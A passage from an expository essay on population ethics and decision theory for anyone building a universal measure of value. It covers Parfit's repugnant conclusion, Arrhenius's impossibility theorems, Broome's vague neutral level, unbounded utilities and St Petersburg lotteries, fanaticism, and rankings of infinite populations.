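Rough comparisons between people can limit that veto. Suppose the builder represents the last person by several utility functions, and on the least favourable of them she loses 1 unit from the change. If each of the other 999 people gains 0.1 units, the total rises by at least 98.9 units whichever function is right, so the change is better. If they gain only 0.001 units each, the change remains unranked. No cycles can arise, because each choice of functions and weights gives a transitive ranking and the builder accepts only comparisons that hold in all of them. But this method requires the builder to compare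 the last person's possible loss with everyone else's gains, which is the kind of comparison that Arrow excluded.

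## Ranking populations of different sizes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed set of people. Someone building a measure of value can use it to weigh Maya's benefit against Leo's, but not to decide whether adding a third person would make the world better. A universal measure has to cover that question too, because the outcomes it ranks include worlds with different numbers of people.

Ordinary policies also change how many people ever live. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) uses the example of safer roads. Many people saved from an early death go on to have children, and the total wellbeing of their descendants usually far exceeds their own. Economists who put a value on road safety nearly always ignore these descendants.

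Climate change raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites a pessimistic scenario, from work by Tamma Carleton and others, in which climate change kills about 7 million people a year by 2100. These deaths and the accompanying migrations will also change how many people are born in every later generation, though Broome does not predict whether the number will rise or fall. If extra lives have any value, good or bad, their value could outweigh that of the deaths.

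Comparing populations of different sizes by their total welfare also requires a meaningful zero, which a cardinal scale does not provide. Two people with welfare of 10 have a total of 20, and three people with welfare of 7 have a total of 21. If we subtract 5 from everyone's number, the totals become 10 and 6, and the order reverses. The same subtraction cannot reverse the order of two populations of equal size. Philosophers usually put the zero at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

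### The mere addition paradox

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a paradox about adding people, which we can follow with some invented numbers.

| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 80 | 8,000 | 80 |
| A+ | 100 at 80 and 100 at 40 | 12,000 | 60 |
| B | 200 at 65 | 13,000 | 65 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, and another hundred people whose lives are worth living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, adding these people cannot make A+ worse than A. B has higher total and average well-being than A+ and no inequality, so it seems better. It seems to follow that B is better than A.

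We can then repeat this with B, adding people with lower but still positive welfare and levelling everyone to slightly above the new average. After enough rounds we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, though each step seemed to be an improvement. This is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

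Someone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this, since a million people at 1 have a total of 1,000,000, compared with 8,000 for A. Ranking by average welfare avoids it by making A+ worse than A, but has other unwelcome results. Adding one tortured person at −100 to A lowers the average only to about 78, whereas adding the hundred people at 40 lowers it to 60, so someone who maximises the average would rather add the tortured person.

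If the ranking is incomplete, A+ might count as not worse than A only because the two are incomparable. B could then be better than A+ without being better than A, which would also block the argument. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists full comparability among the argument's assumptions.

### Four conditions that form a cycle

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has turned Parfit's paradox into a series of theorems. His second theorem uses four conditions, each of which compares populations that are alike in everything except numbers and welfare:

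1. Quality: some population in which everyone has the same, very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. There is some larger number of people at the low level such that it would be at least as good for both groups to be at the middle level.
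3. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the other, the first is better.
4. Dominance addition: if we make everyone in a population better off and add people with positive welfare, the result is at least as good as the original.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short proof that no transitive ranking meets all four. Suppose that 100 people at welfare 80 are the kind of population that Quality describes, that welfare of 1, 2 or 3 counts as very low, and that 10,000 is large enough for inequality aversion.

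| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 100 at 80 | 8,000 | 80 |
| P2 | 100 at 81 and 10,000 at 1 | 18,100 | about 1.8 |
| P3 | 10,100 at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |
| P4 | 10,100 at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

By dominance addition, P2 is at least as good as P1. By inequality aversion, P3 is at least as good as P2, and by egalitarian dominance, P4 is better than P3. So by transitivity P4 is better than P1, but by Quality P1 is at least as good as P4, which completes a cycle. If 10,000 is too few people for inequality aversion, a larger number will produce the same cycle, because Quality applies however large the worse-off population is.

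Any three of the conditions are consistent with one another. Ranking populations by total welfare violates only Quality, and ranking them by average welfare violates only dominance addition. Ranking them by the welfare of their best-off member violates only inequality aversion, and ranking them all as equally good violates only egalitarian dominance. Arrhenius uses similar rankings in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999) to show that the conditions of a related theorem are independent.

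The four conditions require only that we can say whether some lives are better than others, whoever lives them, so they don't need a cardinal scale. Arrhenius notes that the standard remedy for Arrow's theorem is to compare different people's welfare, but this new impossibility arises even with those comparisons. The proof in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) also doesn't assume a complete ranking. The ranking only has to be transitive, with each population at least as good as itself. Leaving two populations unranked still violates any condition that says one is at least as good as the other.

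Dominance addition is the most controversial of the four conditions, because someone might think that adding many poor lives makes a world worse, or object to the inequality in P2. Arrhenius therefore proved another theorem with a weaker condition in its place. The weaker condition requires only that, for some number of lives at some negative welfare level, adding people with positive welfare is always at least as good as adding those lives. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of this theorem, but repaired it by slightly weakening the conclusion.

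The builder could also give up transitivity, and with it the requirement of consistency. She could then accept all four comparisons, but they form a cycle, so they would not help her choose among the four populations. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius (2022) shows that the conflict also returns if we replace claims about what is better with claims about what it would be wrong to choose. If all four populations are available, it is wrong to choose P3, because everyone could be better off in P4. It is then also wrong to choose P2, which is less equal than P3, and therefore wrong to choose P1, which has fewer people than P2, all of them worse off than their counterparts there. By the corresponding version of Quality, if it is wrong to choose P1, it is also wrong to choose P4. Every option is therefore wrong, even though the argument does not use the transitivity of "better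 than".

### Reading the cycle as uncertainty

Eckersley proposed treating such cycles as evidence that we should be uncertain how to rank the populations. He thought that software for high-stakes decisions, such as how to allocate doctors' time, should sometimes leave open which result is better. Training it on people's judgments would not avoid the problem, because any complete ranking it learned would still violate one of the conditions.

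He set Arrow's theorem aside because he thought it depends on being unable to compare people's preferences and on a need for "incentive compatibility", which may not apply to AI systems. He is right about comparing preferences but wrong about incentive compatibility, which means that people have no reason to misreport their preferences and is not among Arrow's four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Arrow's question as how to derive a collective ranking from whatever we know about people's preferences. The impossibility would still hold for a system that knew everyone's true ranking but could not compare people's utilities. Honest reporting is required in a different theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s.

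Eckersley's first result concerns incomplete rankings. A ranking leaves a condition unsettled if the condition calls for one population to be at least as good as another, or better, and the ranking treats the two as incomparable. It violates the condition if it ranks them in a way that contradicts it. Suppose a ranking violates none of the four conditions and leaves only one unsettled. The other three comparisons then form a chain, and by transitivity the chain settles the fourth:

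- If only Quality is unsettled, P4 is better than P3, which is at least as good as P2, which is at least as good as P1. So P4 is better than P1, and the ranking violates Quality.
- If only dominance addition is unsettled, P1 is at least as good as P4, which is better than P3, which is at least as good as P2. So P1 is better than P2, and the ranking violates dominance addition.
- If only inequality aversion is unsettled, the same reasoning makes P2 better than P3.
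- If only egalitarian dominance is unsettled, P3 is at least as good as P4.

Each case contradicts the assumption that the ranking violates nothing, so it must leave at least two conditions unsettled.

The proof works only if the step from P3 to P4 is strict. Eckersley states his general result for cycles in which each population need only be at most as good as the next, but a ranking that treats all the populations as equally good satisfies every step of such a cycle.

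The theorem guarantees two open comparisons in the cycle, but these leave two conditions unsettled only if each condition requires a definite ranking. Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually states dominance addition in a weaker form, which requires only that the enlarged population not be worse. If P1 and P2 are incomparable, this weaker condition is satisfied. A ranking could then leave P1 incomparable with the other three populations and have only Quality unsettled.

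The second result is about someone who thinks that one complete ranking is correct but doesn't know which, so she gives each complete, transitive ranking a probability. If *n* conditions cannot all be true together, every ranking she considers violates at least one of them, so the expected number of violations is at least 1. This number is also the sum of the conditions' probabilities of being false, so at least one of those probabilities must be 1/*n* or more. With four conditions, that is 25%. Eckersley's proof of the same bound is longer and uses the probabilities that one population in each pair is better.

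Someone can meet this bound exactly by giving a probability of 25% to each of four rankings: by total welfare, by average welfare, by the welfare of the best-off person, and one on which all populations are equally good. But hardly anyone would give the last ranking a probability of 25%. Someone who is certain of egalitarian dominance must accept that at least one of the other three conditions is false, and so must give at least one of them a probability of 1/3 or more of being false.

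Both results are lower bounds, and neither shows which comparisons to leave open. The four conditions form six pairs, and the first theorem gives no reason to leave one pair unsettled rather than another. The second theorem gives no reason to doubt Quality more than inequality aversion. To decide, the builder needs independent reasons to think some conditions are more plausible than others.

The cycle is also better evidence for uncertainty than for incomparability. It proves that at least one of the four conditions is false, so anyone who finds them all plausible should become less confident in some of them. But a complete ranking that violates Quality might be correct. Eckersley's objection to adopting such a ranking is practical. People disagree so much about which condition to give up that he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system that makes decisions about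 lives.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the repugnant conclusion. If the builder accepts it too, she can rank populations by total welfare and keep completeness, consistency and cardinal differences. She gives up agreement, at least for now, since most people who hear the conclusion find it hard to believe.

If she ranks by total welfare, she must also accept what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people live in agony, at −50, and 60,000 have lives barely worth living, at 1. Their total is 10,000, so this population ranks above P1, where 100 people flourish and nobody suffers. One could accept the repugnant conclusion but reject this one, because suffering might matter more than happiness. Arrhenius designed his later theorem to address this position. It replaces Quality with a condition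 that rules out the very repugnant conclusion.

A compromise between total and average welfare avoids the problem only until populations get large enough. If we score a population by its total plus 1,000 times its average, P1 gets 88,000 and P4 gets 33,300, but 100,000 people at welfare 3 get 303,000. Eckersley objects to all such exchange rates because the total keeps growing with the population and the average does not, so the total determines the ranking when populations are large enough.

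The economist Tyler Cowen made a more general argument in 1996, which the essay *The train to crazy town* retells. It applies to any theory that can rank any two options and gives some weight to welfare. If small amounts of welfare are repeatedly added to an option that is worse in every other way, either the additions eventually outweigh everything else, or the value of each further addition falls towards zero. The essay gives up complete rankings in response. But Cowen's proof relies on properties of the real numbers, and a ranking that uses a list of numbers can avoid both results. In a lexicographic ranking, every addition to a lower value can count as much as the one before, and no number of them will outweigh a difference in a higher value.

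### Putting some lives or needs first

Suppose we rank populations by the total welfare of all lives at 50 or above, and use the total for the remaining lives only to break ties. P2 then comes first, with 8,100, and P1 second, with 8,000. P3 and P4 have no lives at 50 or above, so they tie at 0, and P4 ranks above P3 because its remaining lives have a higher total. This ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies Quality, but it violates inequality aversion, because no number of people raised from 1 to 2 can make up for the loss of a hundred excellent lives.

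The boundary between higher and lower levels of welfare is hard to place. Thomas imagines a scale on which adjacent levels differ by about the benefit of eating one gram of chocolate. If 50 is the lowest of the higher levels, then a population of one person at 50 ranks above a population of a billion people who are each a gram of chocolate worse off. A defender of the boundary could reply that no finite series of such small steps leads from an excellent life to one barely worth living, but she would then have to explain where the series fails.

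Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, show which assumptions lead to a ranking of this kind. They describe a population by how many people occupy each "position", such as being well fed or being hungry. Two positions are comparable if enough people in the first are at least as good as one person in the second, and the reverse is also true. Their model has four axioms:

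1. The ranking of populations is complete and transitive.
2. Adding the same group of people to two populations never changes which is better.
3. Any population is at least as good as an empty one.
4. If all the positions involved are comparable, enough repetitions of any improvement outweigh any other difference.

A planner's ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if she sorts positions into classes, adds up utilities within each class, and compares the sums class by class, starting with the most basic. If she considers all positions comparable, there is only one class and she is an ordinary utilitarian, so the repugnant conclusion returns. The theorem does not determine which positions she should treat as comparable.

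How a planner describes the positions also matters. Rusonik and colleagues consider a planner who cares about food and, much less, about recreational space trips. Suppose she gives each person one position and puts all well-fed people in the higher class, with a utility of 10 without a trip and 11 with one. If one person without a trip goes hungry, the higher class's total utility falls by 10, but eleven trips for other well-fed people raise it by 11. Enough space trips can therefore outweigh hunger, even though she tried to put food first. She can prevent this by giving each person separate positions for food and travel, and putting both food positions in the higher class.

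The second and third axioms together have the awkward implication that adding people never makes an outcome worse, even if the new people's lives are full of suffering. Rusonik and colleagues chose the third axiom because they did not want a planner to decide that some lives are not worth living. They say that a version of the theorem is possible without it if comparable positions are defined differently.

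Lexical rankings are complete and consistent, but they do not give cardinal differences across the whole scale because they set no rate of exchange between classes. Governments rarely face exact ties in the higher classes, so Rusonik and colleagues suggest that a government could fund an opera with sums too small to noticeably affect more basic needs. Applying that rule pair by pair could break transitivity, as ignoring small differences in risk did.

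### A vague neutral level

Many people have the intuition that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, unless her life is terrible or extraordinarily good. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we are "neutral about making happy people". Broome shares this intuition but argues that we have to give it up.

"Neutral" cannot mean "equally good", for the same reason as in the small-improvement argument. If adding a person at welfare level 30 and adding her at 50 were each exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good. But adding her at 50 is better for her and just as good for everyone else. So at most one level of welfare can be neutral in this sense.

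We might say instead that if the extra person's wellbeing falls anywhere within a range, say from 10 to 60, a world with her is incomparable with a world without her. Broome objects that this makes neutrality "greedy".

| Outcome | Man's welfare | Woman's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Does not exist |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 50 |

B is not worse than A, since it only adds the woman, at a level of wellbeing within the neutral range. C is better than B, because she gains more than the man loses and the result is more equal. So C is not worse than A. But compared with A, C contains a harm to the man and an addition that was supposed to be neutral, so it ought to be worse, yet the addition has cancelled out the harm. By the same reasoning, climate change might not be worse overall, despite all the people it killed, if it also changed the size of the population.

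Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) proposes a single neutral level whose exact position is vague. We subtract this level from each person's welfare before adding up, so a life above it makes the world better and a life below it makes the world worse. If the level could be anything from 0 to 5, the four populations in the cycle score as follows.

| Neutral level | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
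| 0 | 8,000 | 18,100 | 20,200 | 30,300 |
| 2 | 7,800 | −2,100 | 0 | 10,100 |
| 5 | 7,500 | −32,400 | −30,300 | −20,200 |

P4 scores higher than P3, and P3 higher than P2, wherever we set the level, so egalitarian dominance and inequality aversion hold. P1 scores lower than P2 and P4 if the level is 0 but higher than both if it is 5, so dominance addition and Quality are unsettled. These are the only two conditions the proposal leaves unsettled, the fewest possible under Eckersley's theorem.

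Bykvist (2007) describes the dilemma that Broome hoped to escape. A low neutral level leads to the repugnant conclusion, while a high one can make it better to create miserable people than a larger number of people with good lives. If the level is 5, for example, one person at −10 contributes −15 and ten people at 3 contribute −20, so adding the miserable person is better. If the level is 0, adding the ten people is better.

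If the level is vague, neither unwelcome conclusion is definitely true. But each precise level gives a complete ranking, and every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so it is definitely true that at least one condition fails, even if it is not definite which. The builder can keep consistency and a cardinal scale for each precise level, but she has to give up completeness for comparisons that depend on the exact level.

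## Measuring value that has no upper limit

If another good life always adds as much value as the last, no world is the best possible, because any world could have contained more good lives. Standard gambles can still give each outcome a finite score, but some lotteries over those outcomes have no score. Worlds with infinitely many people raise a separate problem that doesn't involve gambles.

### A ticket with no fair price

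Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a woman called Lin who values every extra dollar as much as the last. She finds a ticket for sale for the St Petersburg lottery, an eighteenth-century puzzle. The organiser tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with every further toss.

| Toss on which heads first comes up | Chance | Prize | Chance × prize | Running total |
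|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | $2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | $3 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 | $10 |

If the organiser stopped after ten tosses and paid nothing when all ten were tails, the lottery would have an expected value of $10. The full lottery always pays at least as much as this shortened one and sometimes pays more, so Lin must value it at more than $10. The same reasoning works for any number of tosses, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

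An infinite score doesn't fit either, because every prize in the lottery is finite. If Lin had something worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, she would certainly lose by trading it for the ticket. The ticket is therefore better than everything of finite value and worse than everything of infinite value, and no prize could be exactly as good. New kinds of number don't help, because the same argument applies to any sure prize whose value is one of the new numbers.

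*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so it does not rule out preferences like Lin's. But her preferences violate Continuity if we apply it to the ticket. Continuity would require some gamble between the ticket and nothing to be exactly as good to her as $1,000, and she values even a one-in-a-million chance of the ticket more than that.

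Her preferences can also cost her money. Suppose Lin buys the ticket, and a stranger then offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate St Petersburg lottery in exchange for it. Making the swap requires a $50 trip, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has just paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and she could have worked that out before she left.

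Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle that Lin violates. If someone would prefer one option whatever the answer to some question, she should prefer it before she knows the answer. Savage made this principle central to decision theory for questions with finitely many possible answers. The usual arguments for it are that people who violate it can follow plans that are sure to turn out worse than another available plan, and will sometimes pay to avoid information. Lin has both problems, so Russell and Isaacs conclude that anyone persuaded by these arguments should also accept the principle for questions with infinitely many possible answers.

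### A lottery that is better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano derives a contradiction without assuming that a utility function exists, or even that the ranking is complete or transitive. He makes three assumptions:

1. Antisymmetry: two lotteries are never each better than the other.
2. Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that an even chance of the next outcome, with the baseline otherwise, is better than having the present one for certain.
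3. Dominance: if we divide a lottery into parts, even infinitely many, and replace every part with something better, the new lottery is better.

Suppose someone values every life saved equally and faces a lottery with a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, which is the baseline, a 1/4 chance of saving 1 person, a 1/8 chance of saving 3, a 1/16 chance of saving 9, and so on. After the baseline, the number of lives triples at each step while the chance halves. We can replace each part of the lottery with a coin toss that she prefers.

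| Chance of this part | Lives saved at first | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | Coin toss between 0 and 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | Coin toss between 0 and 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | Coin toss between 0 and 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | Coin toss between 0 and 27 |

By Dominance, the new lottery is better than the old one, but the two are identical. In the new lottery, the chance of saving 1 person is half of 1/2, which is 1/4. The chance of saving 3 is half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and so on down the table. The chance of saving nobody is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 1/2. The lottery is therefore better than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

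A second proof needs less from Dominance, but it requires outcomes to be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/4 chance of costing 3, a 1/8 chance of saving 9, a 1/16 chance of costing 27, and so on. We can group its outcomes in two ways:

- Pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Saving 1 life is twice as likely as losing 3, so the first pair costs a third of a life on average. The next pair costs 3 lives. Every pair is worse than nothing happening.
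- Set the first outcome aside, then pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first of these pairs saves 1 life on average and the next saves 9. Every pair is better than nothing happening, and so is the outcome we set aside.

The lottery is therefore both worse and better than nothing happening. This time we only had to assume that if every part of a lottery is better than a given outcome, so is the whole lottery, and likewise for "worse".

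### Ways to keep unlimited value

Christiano thinks the easiest response is to deny that utilities are unbounded. But he adds that unboundedness is a claim about what people value, so a theorist may not be entitled to deny it.

Another response is to treat any two infinitely good prospects as incomparable. This gives up Dominance, because improving every part of such a prospect would no longer make it better. Someone with this view would not care about an extra dollar in every outcome, or about doubling the chance of every good outcome. More seriously, anyone who thinks value might be unlimited should give some probability, however small, to facing a St Petersburg lottery one day. All her options would then be infinitely good prospects, so she could not rank any of them. A milder version would keep the comparisons that stochastic dominance supports. An extra dollar in every outcome would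 then be an improvement, but many other pairs of prospects would remain unranked.

She could also restrict her ranking to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where none of these contradictions arise. Christiano doubts that this makes sense for someone who thinks value is unlimited. Suppose a child will face infinitely many possible decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. How the parents raise the child affects all these decisions, so their own choice seems to have infinitely many possible outcomes.

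A less restrictive option is to allow infinite lotteries as long as their expected values are finite. Suppose each planet is worth 1, and the chance that the universe has exactly *n* planets is 1/2ⁿ. The universe could have any number of planets, but the expected value is only 2. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extended several standard theories to lotteries of this kind, including bell curves, which have no highest value but a finite average. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to allow unlimited utilities and treats St Petersburg games as second-class options. These theories work if the probabilities of very good outcomes fall quickly enough, which depends on the world and not on how we measure value. Christiano suspects that, given our actual uncertainty, the number of happy people has no finite expected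 value.

In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), Zachary Goodsell aimed to show that ethics can allow unlimited utility and still have a desirable decision theory. His theory keeps completeness, transitivity, Independence and stochastic dominance, but gives up Dominance and Continuity for infinite lotteries. It ranks the St Petersburg ticket above every outcome, and he proved that the principles it keeps are consistent.

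Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, adds that multiplying all the values in two lotteries by the same positive number should not change which is better, and that reversing good and bad should reverse the ranking. These principles give a score to some lotteries that had none. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of −2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of −8, and so on. The running total of its expected value alternates between −1 and 0 forever. But half of the lottery is a certain −2, and the other half is a copy of the whole lottery with every value multiplied by −2. If its score is *v*, then

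*v* = 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × (−2*v*) = −1 − *v*,

so *v* is −1/2.

This score conflicts with another principle that Christiano finds hard to give up: if every part of a lottery is exactly as good as the same outcome, then the whole lottery is exactly as good as that outcome. If we multiply every value in Goodsell's lottery by −1/2, we get 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same chances as before. The first two outcomes average 0, and so does each pair after them. The lottery is therefore worth 0 on Christiano's principle, but 1/4 on Goodsell's. So a measure of value can rank everything and have no upper limit, but only if infinitely many parts worth 0 can make up a lottery worth more than 0.

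### A ceiling on value

Someone building a scale of value can avoid all these contradictions by giving it an upper limit, without changing how she ranks any two outcomes. Suppose she gives a world with *n* good lives a score of *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000). More lives are still always better, but no world reaches a score of 1. Every lottery, even one with infinitely many outcomes, therefore has an expected score between 0 and 1.

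| Good lives | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.000999 |
| 1 million | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.999001 |
| 1 trillion | 0.999999 |

The first thousand lives add 0.000999. Going from a billion lives to a trillion adds 0.000998, so those 999 billion lives count for slightly less than the first thousand. With a higher limit, the same problem would occur at larger numbers.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that defenders of bounded utility also use. He constructed an infinite series of bets that each look favourable to someone with unbounded utilities, but anyone who accepts them all is certain to lose. Nobody could place infinitely many bets, and McGee admitted that the result is mainly of theoretical interest. A reader of the essay compared it to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to go to plus infinity if we pair the terms from the beginning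 and to minus infinity if we set the first term aside and pair the rest. Mathematicians do not conclude from this that there must be a largest integer. But they can say that the sum has no answer, whereas a measure of value has to rank the options somehow.

The essay's author also appeals to introspection, reporting that when they imagine a better and better utopia, the improvements seem to get smaller and approach a limit. This is evidence about one person's values, and the author accepts that other people may report something different. The reader who made the comparison with the sum also asked where the limit could be. A limit low enough to affect real decisions looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while an astronomically high one makes no practical difference.

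Russell and Isaacs prove that complete, transitive preferences satisfy their principle, an infinite version of Independence, exactly when possibly infinite lists of numbers between −1 and 1, compared lexicographically, can represent them. Some things can be infinitely better than others, as when someone prefers any chance of visiting an aquarium to a guaranteed trip to the park. But there cannot be an endless series of outcomes in which each is infinitely better than the last, or even just twice as good. A builder who accepts the principle needs an upper limit at every level of value, but she doesn't need Continuity.

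Russell and Isaacs are not sure that people should accept a bounded scale. McGee himself complained that, on such a scale, a person would have to give up a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today if the bliss started far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs also discuss Methuselah, who would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life to a guaranteed dollar, provided the number of years was large enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but no bounded scale can represent them.

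Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe further costs. Suppose that 10¹⁰ happy years bring someone extremely close to the limit. She can choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years in the second gamble add almost nothing to her score, so she may choose the first gamble to avoid one second of misery.

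A ceiling can also make the value of helping people depend on strangers nobody can affect. On the scale for good lives, adding a thousand lives to an empty universe is worth about a million times as much as adding them to one that already contains a billion. So if a great many people had flourished in distant galaxies long ago, ending extreme poverty on Earth would matter very little, an implication Beckstead and Thomas find implausible.

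This objection relies on the principle that we can compare options while ignoring whatever they don't affect. Russell proves in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that a general form of this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if sufficiently large gains far away can always make up for losses nearby. The conflict comes from lotteries like the St Petersburg lottery. A builder who rejects a ceiling in order to ignore distant galaxies may therefore have to consider them anyway.

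### Tiny chances of enormous value

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a person on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each new offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

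Every trade looks good, but she has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death. A theory has three ways to respond, and each looks bad:

- A *timid* theory rejects some trade of this kind, however many extra years the devil offers for the slightly lower probability.
- A *reckless* theory accepts them all, and so gives up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of something enormous.
- A non-transitive theory approves of every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

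Whether someone who maximises expected utility is timid or reckless depends only on whether her utilities have a ceiling. Suppose she scores *n* extra years as *n*/(*n* + 100). She accepts the first five trades, which give her a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years and an expected score of about 0.994016. The sixth ticket would have a 99.4% chance of working. Even if success scored 1, the ticket's expected score would be only about 0.994015, so she would refuse it however many years it promised.

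Timidity is hard to defend even when the payoff is already unlikely. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that no number of lives saved with a 9.9% chance would be better. We can improve the raffle in small steps. In the first step, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. In the second, it saves 100,000 in 99% of cases and 998 in the rest. Each step multiplies the likely benefit of winning by ten and reduces the unlikely one by one life. After a thousand steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A defender of the theory has to say which step was not an improvement or give up transitivity.

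She might instead keep value unlimited and ignore outcomes whose probabilities fall below some threshold. But whether an outcome falls below it can depend on how finely we describe it. "Ten happy years" may be likely, while each exact way of spending them is extremely unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by using the best and worst tails of a lottery only to break ties. Even then, with a threshold of one in 100,000, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. She would also still accept long shots with probabilities slightly above the threshold.

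A ceiling doesn't rule out strange long shots either. Suppose nearly everyone in a future utopia believes the past was also wonderful, but according to a few unlikely conspiracy theories, earlier generations suffered and hid the evidence. If the official history is true, the world is already close to the ceiling, so a benefit for everyone alive adds very little. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theories are true might therefore have a higher expected score.

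Someone who is reckless would give up any guaranteed number of happy years for a tiny chance of a large enough number, so she should also give them up for the same chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who could use their resources to build a splendid but finite utopia. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for a way to achieve infinite value, and would keep looking as their hopes faded unless they became completely certain that no way existed. Recklessness might not change much of what we do now, since the best way to achieve infinite value may be to help civilisation survive and flourish. But it would change our reasons, so that the main reason to avoid smoking might be that a longer life gives scientists more time to make you immortal.

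A builder who is almost sure that value has an upper limit may still be reckless. Suppose she is unsure which theory of value is right, each theory has a utility function, and she applies Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people. Her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight for every theory she takes seriously. If any of these functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, except in special cases where theories cancel out. She would then be reckless even if she gave that theory a probability of one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be a reason not to treat uncertainty about values in this way. She could avoid the problem by always following the theory she found most probable, but she would then ignore everything the other theories imply, however confident she was that one of the others was right.

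### Infinitely many people

If infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1, their total is infinite, and it remains infinite if one of them dies. A builder can't use totals to explain why the death made the world worse. She could fall back on the Pareto principle, but Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, give a short proof, which they credit to the philosopher Amanda Askell, that a complete ranking is then impossible if it also has to be impartial. The two conditions on the ranking are:

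1. Strong Pareto: if one world is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better.
2. Permutation Invariance: if we make the same exchange of places between people in two worlds, their order does not change.

The same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, exist in all three of the following worlds. Anyone not listed as happy in a world has a welfare of 0 there.

| World | People with a welfare of 1 |
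|---|---|
| Evens | 2, 4, 6, 8, … |
| Odds | 1, 3, 5, 7, … |
| Evens minus one | 4, 6, 8, 10, … |

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that Evens is better than Odds. Exchange person 1 with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on. This turns Evens into Odds and Odds into Evens, so by Permutation Invariance, Odds is better than Evens, which is a contradiction. Odds cannot be better for the same reason. If the ranking is complete, the two worlds must be equally good.
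2. Exchange person 1 with person 4, person 3 with person 6, person 5 with person 8, and so on, leaving person 2 alone. This turns Odds into Evens minus one, and the reverse. By the same reasoning, these two worlds are also equally good.
3. By transitivity, Evens and Evens minus one are equally good. But Evens is better for person 2 and the same for everyone else, so by Strong Pareto it is better.

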